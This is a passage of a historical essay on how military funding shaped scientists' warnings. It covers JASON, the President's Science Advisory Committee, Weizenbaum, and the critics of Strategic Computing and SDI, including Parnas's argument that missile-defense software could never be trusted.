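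Conviction, rather than fear, also kept some scientists out of public arguments. *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military* (2016) describes a generation who felt they could best pursue ethical choices from within government. Such a scientist might have warned officials without the public ever hearing of it. The same essay dates the collapse of this confidence to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the Vietnam War divided scientists, often by age. Younger scientists led attempts to separate universities from military laboratories such as Lincoln Laboratory. Kaiser recounts that protests against military research at MIT in November 1969 ended in clashes with the police. MIT later gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, but kept Lincoln.

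### Weizenbaum at MIT

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had freedom in his research while receiving defense funding. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed statements into questions. His paper acknowledged support from Project MAC, an MIT program funded by ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. ELIZA had no obvious military use, and nothing suggests that an official asked for it.

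Weizenbaum was disturbed that people who knew ELIZA understood nothing still confided in it, and that some psychiatrists suggested programs like it could treat patients. He set out his worries in the journal *Science* in 1972 and at length in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The book's main claim is that computers should not do certain jobs, such as those that call for compassion or wisdom, even if they become able to.

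Weizenbaum also criticized the speech-understanding machines that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying several laboratories to build in the early 1970s. He argued that governments did little telephone surveillance partly because a person had to listen to every call, and that a machine could sort the calls instead. This was a warning about use risk, and today's speech recognition makes such sorting cheap.

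In a 1976 review, John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory largely on ARPA money, called the accusation that the Pentagon wanted speech recognition for eavesdropping "biased, baseless, false." He said the committee of scientists behind the project had proposed it for quite different reasons. The review supports Kevles's side because McCarthy credits scientists with the idea for the program and plainly believed what he wrote. But his reply was about motives, and officials who had never thought of eavesdropping could still have ended up with a machine that was good at it.

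Weizenbaum kept his post at MIT until he retired in 1988. Leading colleagues attacked his book, but there is no good evidence that ARPA tried to punish him for it. So a researcher in a department that relied on military money could publicly condemn a military project and keep his job.

It is less clear that ARPA's style of funding made this possible. Weizenbaum had been a full professor since 1970, and he wrote much of the book on leave from MIT. He was also moving away from technical research, so losing a grant would have hurt him less than it would have hurt most of his colleagues. His protection came mainly from tenure. A graduate student on the speech project would have been just as free to choose an algorithm, but much less free to say that the project should stop. The example of one famous critic also doesn't show how many other people kept similar doubts to themselves.

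Weizenbaum's explanation for his colleagues' attitude was fairly close to Kevles's view. He mostly blamed their faith in calculation and the excuse that someone else would build the technology if they did not, and gave much less weight to fear of sponsors. His warning does not seem to have affected the speech program. DARPA let it end in 1976, by most accounts because officials doubted that the systems were practical, a concern about reliability.

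### Where the two camps part

Historians have disputed Forman's claim of distortion for decades, and Berfrois describes them as still trading "barbs" over it. Both camps still accept that defense agencies dominated the funding of physics and that the money made the field much larger. They also agree that physicists sought out the money and helped design the programs it paid for, and that most physicists felt free.

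The review essay *Merchants of Certainty* describes the argument between Kevles and Forman as one about scientists' "agency and self-awareness." They differ most sharply over self-awareness. Kevles's case relies on the choices physicists made, so it assumes those choices were really theirs. Forman thinks a patron can influence what a scientist finds interesting without the scientist noticing. *Merchants of Certainty* notes that the CIA at key moments paid to promote science's reputation for free inquiry, which is some reason to be wary of the period's talk about it. But this doesn't show that any particular physicist was wrong about his own motives.

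Suppose a physicist in 1955 wanted to work on masers, and the Navy wanted masers too. Kevles would count the decision to build one as the physicist's own, while Forman would say the Navy's money had already helped make the physicist want to.

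## The case for advisers inside the system: JASON and the President's science advisers

People who defend the inside adviser care less about which research topics military money favored than about whether bad news reaches someone with the power to respond. They point out that only people who have seen secret data can recognize many of a weapon's dangers. An official can easily dismiss a critic who hasn't seen the data or who opposes the military on everything else, but is more likely to listen to someone who has been useful before and has nothing to gain from the program. A private warning from such a person might stop a program when years of public protest would not.

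The science writer Ann Finkbeiner argues in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) that a government that wants the truth about defense science needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you." She makes this case for JASON, a group of academics who have advised the US military and other agencies since 1960. One of JASON's clients described to her a hypothetical agency director who wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own advisory board is reluctant to kill it and politely recommends more research. The director then takes the technology to JASON, which the client compared to throwing raw meat to a lion.

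Finkbeiner also gives a real example, the Army's plan for a rail gun, which uses electric current instead of explosives to fire a projectile. JASON found that such a gun could outshoot ordinary artillery but that fitting one on a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon ended the program. This warning was about reliability, which a sponsor has its own reasons to want. It is harder to get officials to act on a warning about a weapon that works.

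### How JASON works

After Sputnik, about 20 physicists, most of them theorists, formed JASON to advise the government on nuclear matters. In effect, they made the summer studies of the 1950s permanent. The group had about 70 members by 2026, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a listing of a Pentagon contract notice.

Most JASON members are professors with top-secret clearances who spend up to six weeks each summer working together in La Jolla, California. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, and Finkbeiner reports that they could have made ten times that by consulting for industry. A professor who annoys a client still has a university job to go back to, which removes one common reason for self-censorship.

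JASON's management invites new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the management asks them to leave. The Pentagon picks most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defense industry. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, observed in 2020 that self-selection stops officials from packing the panel with political allies. But it also lets a group keep choosing people like its current members. JASON did not begin admitting non-physicists until the 1970s, after some acrimony, and in 2011 10% of its members were women.

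A JASON study starts when an agency brings a question. JASON and the agency narrow the question to a specific one with a technical answer, because JASON does not advise on policy. The money goes through MITRE, a nonprofit corporation that manages JASON under a Pentagon contract. The main contract pays for no research, but any government agency can order a study under it, according to an official quoted in Steven Aftergood's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019). In 2011 JASON had between five and ten clients, and the Department of Energy, a Pentagon research office and the intelligence agencies brought about 60% of the questions.

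The client owns the finished report. Between half and three-quarters of the studies are classified, and a client can withhold the others too. The Department of Agriculture, for example, refused to release an unclassified 2016 study of how to estimate crop production. Its lawyers argued that the law protects an agency's internal deliberations.

JASON's design therefore protects its members well against self-censorship and keeps the sponsor from choosing them. It does much less to prevent agenda effects and suppression, because clients choose the questions and control the answers. Clients told Finkbeiner that they don't ask JASON unless they really want to know, and an agency that would rather not hear about a danger can choose not to ask.

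Having many clients and many kinds of scientist helps somewhat. After JASON recruited biologists in the 1990s, it studied whether the Navy's sonar exercises were causing whales to beach themselves. Oreskes found that Navy-funded oceanographers had neglected this subject for decades.

### Two studies from the Vietnam War

By 1966 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for more than a year to stop it from sending troops and supplies south. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to know whether the bombing was working and what might work better. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, 47 JASON members and 20 analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which then managed JASON, studied both questions that summer. On August 30 they told McNamara in person that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war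 in the South.

They also offered an alternative. Seymour Deitchman, one of the analysts, recalls in *An Insider's Account* that he and five members worked out the basic plan in an afternoon. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) set out the details. Aircraft would scatter small mines across the trails through Laos and drop microphones to pick up exploding mines and passing trucks. Patrol planes would listen around the clock and call in strikes with cluster bombs. The plan needed about 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 microphones a month, and would cost about $800 million a year.

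The scientists expected a long war. They hoped that cutting the supply lines would shrink the battles in the highlands, reduce casualties and let the fighting taper off, with less risk of a wider war. They warned that the North Vietnamese might find ways around the first version of the barrier within a few months, so it was worth building only if the military kept improving it. They also said it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working.

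The advice quickly reached the President. In his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written that October, McNamara proposed a barrier that would cost about $1 billion and need 10,000 to 20,000 troops. The part in Laos became Operation Igloo White, the sensor network that Edwards treats as a model of closed-world thinking. According to *Essentially Annihilated*, the Nautilus Institute's short history of JASON, the studies of the bombing and the barrier were a major influence on McNamara's view that the United States could not win.

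But the bombing of the North continued until 1968. The scientists had told McNamara that it was failing and had suggested a system of sensors to replace it. McNamara largely believed them, but the military added the sensors to the bombing instead of replacing it. Finkbeiner told National Public Radio, in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, that the sensors did not work perfectly but laid the groundwork for modern electronic warfare.

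No one had requested the second study. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that in the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior official with access to President Johnson suggest that the military could "toss in a nuke" now and then to keep the enemy uncertain. In an interview for Web of Stories, Dyson connected the idea with Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who advised the president, and said he did not know whether Taylor was serious. Dyson and three other scientists decided to study what tactical nuclear weapons would do for the United States in Vietnam.

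Dyson, Gomer and colleagues put about three months of combined work into *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967). They write that they considered only strikes on military targets, to avoid political and moral judgments as far as possible. They found that an enemy who moved in small groups under forest cover offered few targets. Nuclear explosions could block the trails with fallen trees, but the North Vietnamese could probably cut new paths within weeks or months, and "a tree can only be blown down once." An entirely nuclear version of the bombing campaign against the North would use about 3,000 weapons a year.

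The United States also had much more to lose if the other side responded with nuclear weapons. Its forces were crowded into 14 bases, and about 100 small nuclear weapons fired from outside the bases could have all but destroyed U.S. forces' ability to fight. The study also has a few pages on politics. Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* includes its conclusion that the political effects of using such weapons first "would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic."

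This was a warning about use risk in terms a military planner could accept. The four scientists could read the secret war games that seemed to favor nuclear weapons. They noticed that the games exaggerated what the weapons could do, partly because each game covered only a few days of intense battle. They estimated that in a long war the enemy would retreat into the forests and the result would be a stalemate. Outside critics could have made the moral argument, but they could not have found this flaw without seeing the games.

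The report's effect is much less clear. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the report's authors wrote that military experts and the public already widely agreed that using them would do too much political damage, so the decision would probably have been the same without the report. *Essentially Annihilated* credits the other two 1966 studies with changing McNamara's mind but makes no such claim for this one. The report stayed classified until 2002, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. The Nautilus Institute had waited 19 years for an answer to its request for the report.

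### Nuclear testing and artificial intelligence

JASON's best-known success is a study of nuclear testing. In 1995 the Department of Energy asked whether the United States could keep its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without test explosions. The Stanford physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and experienced designers from the weapons laboratories took part. The group concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing weapons without testing them, as long as it kept inspecting and maintaining them. It also found that the very small tests some officials wanted to keep would add little.

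In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, and the country signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the following year. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force, but the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992.

Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed Clinton to sign the test ban treaty, and Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* credits it with helping to bring the treaty about. The study came at the right moment, from people who had seen the classified data and whom weapons designers respected. But Clinton already wanted a test ban. The study gave him a valuable technical answer to the treaty's opponents, though it didn't have to persuade a sponsor to give up something the sponsor wanted.

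The George W. Bush administration wanted a new bomb, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. According to Finkbeiner, a JASON study of the existing stockpile helped defeat the plan. Congress has also sometimes refused to renew funding for a nuclear weapons program until JASON has reviewed it. In such cases, the adviser's influence depends on Congress, which controls the money, also reading its reports.

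In January 2017 JASON completed a study of AI for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. The Pentagon's research office wanted to know which developments mattered for defense and how to assess artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any task a human can. JASON described rapid progress in neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. It also cautioned the military that engineers could not check or debug a neural network as they would ordinary software, and that small changes to an image could fool one. JASON considered these weaknesses a serious obstacle to using AI in lethal systems, where someone has to be accountable for mistakes.

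Those are mostly reliability risks. JASON set loss-of-control risk aside, reporting that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed." It saw a revolution in AI generally but no sign of one in AGI, and it advised the Pentagon to invest only modestly in AGI. JASON also gave little attention to surveillance and other harms from systems that work as intended, which is unsurprising for a group that leaves policy to its clients.

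JASON's technical picture is now out of date. General-purpose models write software, do advanced mathematics and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the largest AI companies openly pursue the AGI that JASON treated as a small part of the field. This shows a limit to the case for inside advisers. A security clearance helped Dyson criticize secret war games, but it was little help in forecasting AI in 2017, when most of the important research was public. It doesn't show that JASON was telling the Pentagon what it wanted to hear, since many computer scientists with no military money would have agreed with JASON at the time.

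It is also hard to say what the report changed. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles for AI that include reliability and traceability, but by then many other people had recommended similar principles.

### Two attempts to end the contract

JASON's clients have twice tried to end the arrangement. The first was DARPA, which had paid for much of JASON's work since the beginning. In late 2001 it insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members refused because they did not think the three met their standards, and DARPA canceled its contract of about $1.5 million. This threatened JASON's whole budget, because other agencies' money also passed through DARPA.

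A DARPA spokesperson said JASON was too oriented toward physics and had not adjusted to the end of the Cold War. "That's nonsense," the JASON physicist Roy Schwitters replied in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), pointing to the biologists, chemists and computer scientists the group had recruited. Several members believed that DARPA wanted some control over JASON's agenda. DARPA's complaint had some basis, since the Nautilus Institute counted only 19 non-physicists among about 50 members. But even if JASON needed other expertise, DARPA could still have been wrong to choose the people itself.

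Phone calls and emails went up and down the defense hierarchy, and Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, urged congressional leaders to fund JASON. The office directly above DARPA then took over as sponsor, signing a $3.3 million contract in May, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). JASON kept its members and its right to choose them, but lost about three months to uncertainty.

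The second attempt came on March 28, 2019, when Pentagon officials canceled the competition for a new main contract three days before the existing one expired. They wrote that their research office now needed only one study, so an open-ended contract did not make economic sense. Someone familiar with JASON told Defense One that the group was set up to do 10 to 15 studies a year and could not survive on one. The decision also cut off other agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons and had JASON studies under way.

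Aftergood, who worked at the Federation of American Scientists, suspected that JASON's bluntness was the reason. "They were offering the opposite of cheerleading," he told National Public Radio. Others doubted it. A former intelligence official told Defense News that people were drawing connections that didn't exist, and that the one JASON study the official had come across in more than a decade "didn't really represent reality." Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, wanted to know who had used the group's work and whether it had helped them.

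No document shows that a particular report provoked the cancellation. The cancellation also cut off agencies that paid for their own studies, so saving money is a weak explanation, although the Pentagon did cover some of the group's overhead. The research office may have been indifferent to JASON. In that case, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) argued, it was pointless to force the office to keep sponsoring the group when other agencies wanted it.

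In June 2019 the NNSA stepped in with a $5 million deal for JASON to do three studies, and it later extended the deal by up to a year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to make its own arrangement with the group. The Pentagon then requested no money for it in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead. In March 2021 the Pentagon signed a new contract with MITRE, which Defense Daily lists as worth up to $47 million.

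JASON was still active in 2026. In March the Pentagon raised the limit on the JASON contract (GovContractFinder, *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program*, 2026). By HigherGov's count, the Pentagon had committed $52.3 million under that contract. It also gave MITRE a management order worth up to $7.0 million, which runs to the end of February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). In May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage JASON under the next contract. It planned to consider only research centers with close ties to the government or a university, because it wanted unbiased research.

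JASON survived both times because someone other than the unhappy client wanted its advice. The members' independence mattered, but they also needed someone to pay for their summer work in La Jolla.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) advised only the president. Eisenhower created it in 1957, after Sputnik, by moving the 1951 advisory committee into the White House. Its members were much like JASON's, and a few scientists belonged to both. But the president appointed PSAC's members, and they advised on policy as well as technical questions.

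PSAC had influence while presidents wanted its advice. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger 2011) describes how the physicists Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi used their access to push Eisenhower toward a nuclear test ban. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later played a key part in getting the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ratified. Warnings about use risk from people who had helped build the weapons thus contributed to a treaty.

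The same arrangement broke down under President Nixon. In 1969 the White House science office asked Richard Garwin to lead a review of the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. Garwin was a physicist at IBM who belonged to both PSAC and JASON. His panel recommended that the government withdraw its support, but the White House kept the report confidential and continued to back the plane.

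In 1970 Garwin testified against the plane before Congress. He spoke for himself and relied on public information, without disclosing what the panel had told the president. He argued that the plane made little economic sense and that at takeoff it would make as much noise as about 50 ordinary jets. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, and the government released the panel's report that summer after a lawsuit. Garwin's public testimony helped stop the plane after the private warning had failed, though environmental groups, economists and skeptical senators had also campaigned against it.

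The other dispute was over antiballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. In March 1968 Garwin and Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat such a system, for example with decoys. Nixon announced a new version, Safeguard, in 1969, and several former presidential science advisers publicly opposed it. That August the Senate came within one vote of blocking it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on such systems in 1972.

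In January 1973 Nixon announced the end of the White House science office, and PSAC ended with it. Bridger argues that he dismantled the system because a few advisers had opposed him publicly and persuasively. The administration described the change as streamlining, and the same reorganization did close other White House offices. Anger at the advisers very likely played a part, but it was probably not the only motive. Bridger writes that later administrations drew more of their advisers from military and industrial work and often expected them to approve decisions already made. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976.

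People who favor inside advice can blame Garwin for this. A president who expects advisers to testify against him will stop asking them hard questions, and the country then loses the private warnings that might have worked. But the White House had already rejected Garwin's advice about the plane, so his silence would have preserved the committee's access without changing that decision. Garwin held that a scientist who served the president still had the right to speak to Congress, provided he kept the committee's advice confidential.

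The punishment fell on the committee rather than on Garwin, who kept his clearances and reputation, stayed in JASON, and advised the government for decades after he testified. JASON has avoided similar punishment partly by staying out of policy. This makes JASON easier for officials to trust, but it also means the group would not have testified against the plane.

### Secrecy and complicity

Critics say that in return for access, inside advisers have to keep secrets from the public, and they lend their skill and reputation to whatever the sponsor does next.

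A 2026 dispute over plutonium shows the harm secrecy can do. The NNSA is spending billions of dollars to resume large-scale production of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and it often justifies this by saying the old ones are aging. Congress ordered a JASON study of pit aging. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the program, asked for the unclassified summary, the NNSA redacted the whole text. The released copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) has two blank pages, each marked with the code for the exemption that protects internal deliberations.

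In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), its senior scientist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the NNSA was suppressing analysis that went against its plans. The NNSA released the text on August 7, about three weeks later. JASON wrote in its summary that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. It also recommended establishing pit production capabilities in case aging caused problems later.

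Each side could therefore cite the study in its favor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) stressed the slow aging, while Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, wrote more cautiously that the findings might complicate the agency's case. The NNSA delayed a finding that was inconvenient for its program, which counts as suppression, but its motive is less certain. The cover page limited distribution to the agency and its contractors even though the text was unclassified, so officials may have been following a routine. The NNSA has continued to withhold the full report.

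JASON's earlier work on plutonium pits raises a different worry, about dependence on a single client. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. In November 2019, a few months after the NNSA had rescued the group, JASON sent the agency a short letter calling for the country to re-establish pit production "expeditiously." The NNSA later used the letter to help justify its plans. There is no evidence that the rescue influenced the letter, and researchers had seen some signs of aging since 2006. But JASON depended heavily at the time on one client that wanted a particular answer, which its design is supposed to prevent.

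JASON's members reply that secrecy is a reason to have people like them. Scientists on classified programs work in small, isolated groups and cannot send their results out for ordinary peer review. Without visitors who have clearances and jobs elsewhere, these groups may lose touch with reality. The members believe they have saved the government from spending billions of dollars on technologies that would not have worked. They may well be right, but JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice and most of its reports remain secret, so the public has to judge inside advisers largely on the word of the advisers and their clients.

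Secrecy can also be hard on the advisers. JASON's report titles were not secret, so Dyson's friends in France and Italy could see that he had written about using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, but not that he had argued against it. He accepted some unpleasant consequences because he thought the report would help anyone in the Pentagon who opposed using the weapons.

The charge of complicity is strongest in the case of the electronic barrier. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, opposed the war but helped design the barrier because he hoped it would end the war sooner. According to Bridger, he was devastated when military leaders used the work to promote what he had wanted to prevent. He and a few others resigned quietly and stayed out of the campus protests. By then, many younger scientists saw the government's advisers as naive and complicit, and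 some refused to take advisory roles.

The members have a better answer on nuclear weapons. The first of them had worked on the atomic bomb or trained under people who had, and they felt an obligation to help control it. "We feel responsible to the heritage," Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become JASON's head, told Finkbeiner in 2011. Convincing a president that the country could stop testing the weapons would have been much harder without people who understood them in detail.

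The difference may be that in the studies of nuclear testing and of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, the advisers were judging other people's plans and had no stake in a particular answer. The barrier was their own plan, and they depended on the military to use it as they intended. Inside advisers seem more reliable when they test a sponsor's ideas than when they propose new ones.

A scientist can also change roles. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, was one of the five members who sketched the barrier with Deitchman in 1966. Three years later he helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that in 2026 asked for JASON's summary and published the blacked-out pages.

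## The case for critics who refuse the money: computing and missile defense

Kendall had become an outside critic. People who favor outside critics argue that an inside adviser who hopes to be useful again has a reason to suggest repairs, even when the honest advice would be to stop. They accept that such an adviser can tell a sponsor that a weapon will fail, but they expect calls to end a program to come from people it does not pay.

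American computing in the 1980s is a good test of this view. The Pentagon offered researchers large new sums for AI and missile defense, and some computer scientists and physicists refused the money and said why.

### Strategic Computing and its critics

In October 1983 DARPA announced a program to create "machine intelligence" for the armed forces. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help aircrews in combat, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. DARPA chose products that needed better machine vision, speech and reasoning than anyone had, so that building them would advance the research. Companies would build the products using university research.

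The planners wanted AI because ordinary programs failed when an enemy did something new. In a recent conflict, they wrote, four aircraft had approached a radar in a group and then split in four directions. The radar's computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home took several days to fix the problem. DARPA hoped for machines that could adapt on the spot. The planners also expected that a defense against nuclear missiles would have to react so quickly that commanders would rely almost completely on automation.

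The main critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) recounts the group's history. People in the field knew the Xerox center as a place to do computing research without pressure to apply for DARPA money. Its managers did not support the activism but threatened no one over it. One CPSR founder, Severo Ornstein, had earlier worked on a military air defense system. Another, Lucy Suchman, later co-wrote the 2024 study of Pentagon solicitations with Widder and Gururaja.

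In 1984 Ornstein, Suchman and Brian Smith, CPSR's first president, published a critique of Strategic Computing. They made the same case in an assessment reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1985). They objected to automating critical decisions in situations where neither people nor machines could decide reliably. They did not object to military projects as such, and they called AI a powerful technology.

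Their argument began with three changes in warfare. Weapons had become more destructive, commanders controlled them through larger and less direct systems, and battles moved faster. Together, these changes meant a small mistake could lead to a catastrophe before anyone could correct it. DARPA proposed to deal with the speed by letting computers make more of the decisions, although computers had helped to create it.

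The three authors also cited false alarms in American missile warning systems, caused by a moonrise, a flock of geese and a failing computer chip. Once, an operator loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive, and the system treated the exercise as real. Each time, people with common sense stopped the response because they had enough time to do so. The authors argued that an automated system would need the same common sense, which nobody knew how to program. Someone who gives a friend directions can leave out what to do about fallen trees or flat tires because the friend will cope, but programmers would have to tell a machine everything it might need to know in a war, and they cannot list it all.

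The critics also blamed their own profession. AI researchers wanted more funding, so they made promises they could not keep, and officials believed them. At a Senate hearing in 1984, Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake during a missile attack. DARPA's director answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Funding can hide a risk even when no one suppresses a warning, because a researcher who exaggerates what a system can do to win a grant also understates the chance that it will fail.

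Part of the critique is out of date. Machine translation, which it cited as a broken promise, now works well, and current AI models have much of the everyday knowledge that programs of the 1980s lacked. The critique's point about time has held up better, because people still cannot correct a machine's mistake if it acts before they can respond.

CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue that computerized weapons were wrong or that they would not work. Smith preferred technical arguments, and these dominated the group's early publications. The outsiders therefore mostly warned that the weapons would be unreliable. Unlike many inside advisers, they wanted the government to respond by keeping computers out of certain decisions altogether.

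Members faced consequences for joining, though usually modest ones. A major computing conference refused the group a booth, and some members lost opportunities because the military funded so much of their field. Strategic Computing was popular with computer scientists, including some at the Xerox center. DARPA went ahead with it and had spent about $1 billion on it by 1993, according to Finn and DuPont.

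### Parnas leaves the missile defense panel

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting program was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. A large network of computers would control sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to find and destroy Soviet missiles.

Two years later the program's office invited David Parnas, a software expert at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing. The panel had nine members, whom the office paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on June 28, 1985, and sent eight short essays with his letter. The essays appear in Parnas, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

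1. Engineers can trust a bridge after a limited number of tests because a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect. Software does not behave like this. One small error can cause a complete failure in a case that nobody tried, and a large program has far too many cases to try them all.
2. Programmers therefore come to trust large programs by using them for a long time under real conditions and fixing the errors that appear.
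3. Missile defense software would never go through such a period. Its designers could not know exactly how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, and the enemy would attack the computers too. Only a nuclear war would be a realistic test, and it would be over before anyone could fix anything.
4. Better programming methods, AI and mathematical proof would not remove the problem. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody could be sure of having written the right specification for a battle that had never happened.

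Parnas claimed that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the software, not that it was certain to fail. The United States could not give up its own missiles in return for a shield it did not trust, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if the shield might work. A flaw in the software would thus undermine the program's whole purpose.

John McCarthy, the Stanford AI researcher who had attacked Weizenbaum's book, disagreed in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He wrote that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it does not answer Parnas's point about the specification.

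The panel, by then calling itself the Eastport Study Group, answered in December with *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*. It agreed that earlier designs had neglected the software and relied too much on central control, and it recommended a looser system whose battle stations could each fight largely on their own. Engineers could then test small parts and infer how the whole would perform, and the group considered such software feasible. Parnas replied that the stations would still need one another's data to tell warheads from decoys. If so, they would not be independent, and engineers could not judge the whole system by testing its parts.

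The panel had therefore listened to part of the criticism. It gave the sponsor the unwelcome news that the existing approach to software was wrong, but proposed a way to continue, whereas Parnas told the sponsor to stop. That autumn, Parnas and Weizenbaum debated two members of the panel in public at MIT. Jon Jacky, a critic of the program who attended, recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023) that the national press covered the debate.

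Parnas also criticized other scientists' motives. In his resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote, he wrote that at the first meetings he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone." In *SDI*, Parnas (1988) wrote that none of the scientists he had asked for comments disputed his technical conclusions. They told him the program should continue because the money would advance computer science. Parnas thought that taking money for a shield one believed to be impossible was close to fraud.

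If he was right, self-censorship was widespread, since people who shared his doubts kept them from the public while they took the money. But his evidence is his own account of private conversations, and some colleagues did not share his doubts. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reports that other panel members thought he had acted too hastily, because their job was to explore problems and try to solve them. Some supporters also had moral reasons. Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018) quotes a statement from a November 1985 seminar, whose signers found defense "morally preferable" to a standoff between offensive weapons.

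Parnas has some independent support. The physicist John Bardeen had resigned from the White House Science Council because Reagan announced the program without consulting the council. Bridger quotes Bardeen as saying in 1985 that few scientists inside or outside the administration considered the shield feasible, but that it had plenty of supporters because the weapons laboratories and the aerospace industry stood to gain so much from it.

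### The physicists' pledge

In 1985 the missile defense office was recruiting university scientists and publicizing how eagerly they had responded. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by pledging "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds." According to the text Thomsen reproduces, the signers believed that a reliable shield was impossible and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They also feared that the program would make it harder to separate open research from secret research. They argued that anyone who took part would lend their university's name to the program while officials were using such names to win support in Congress.

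The pledge did best in physics. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today. By May 1986 the organizers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They counted majorities in 59 physics departments. By their figures, 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that a British version reached, 545 signed it, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

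Support for refusing the money was weaker where the program had more to offer. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of its faculty had shown some interest in the contracts. Opponents at industrial and government laboratories urged Congress in a letter to limit the program but did not promise to refuse its money. Laboratory staff have little control over who funds them, so for some, keeping such a promise might have meant resigning.

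Even professors expected to lose funding by signing the pledge. "That's where the money is these days," the physicist Peter Meyers said in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Many of the signers ordinarily accepted other military funding, according to a press release that Bridger cites, and they had reason to worry about losing that too. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, who was about to become undersecretary of defense, told senators he was not interested in funding anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research."

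A petition shows only what its signers think, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen physicists. By 54% to 29%, they called the program a step in the wrong direction, but 77% favored basic laboratory research on missile defense. Many physicists therefore shared the signers' doubts about the program, but the signers' refusal to do research for it went further than most physicists thought necessary.

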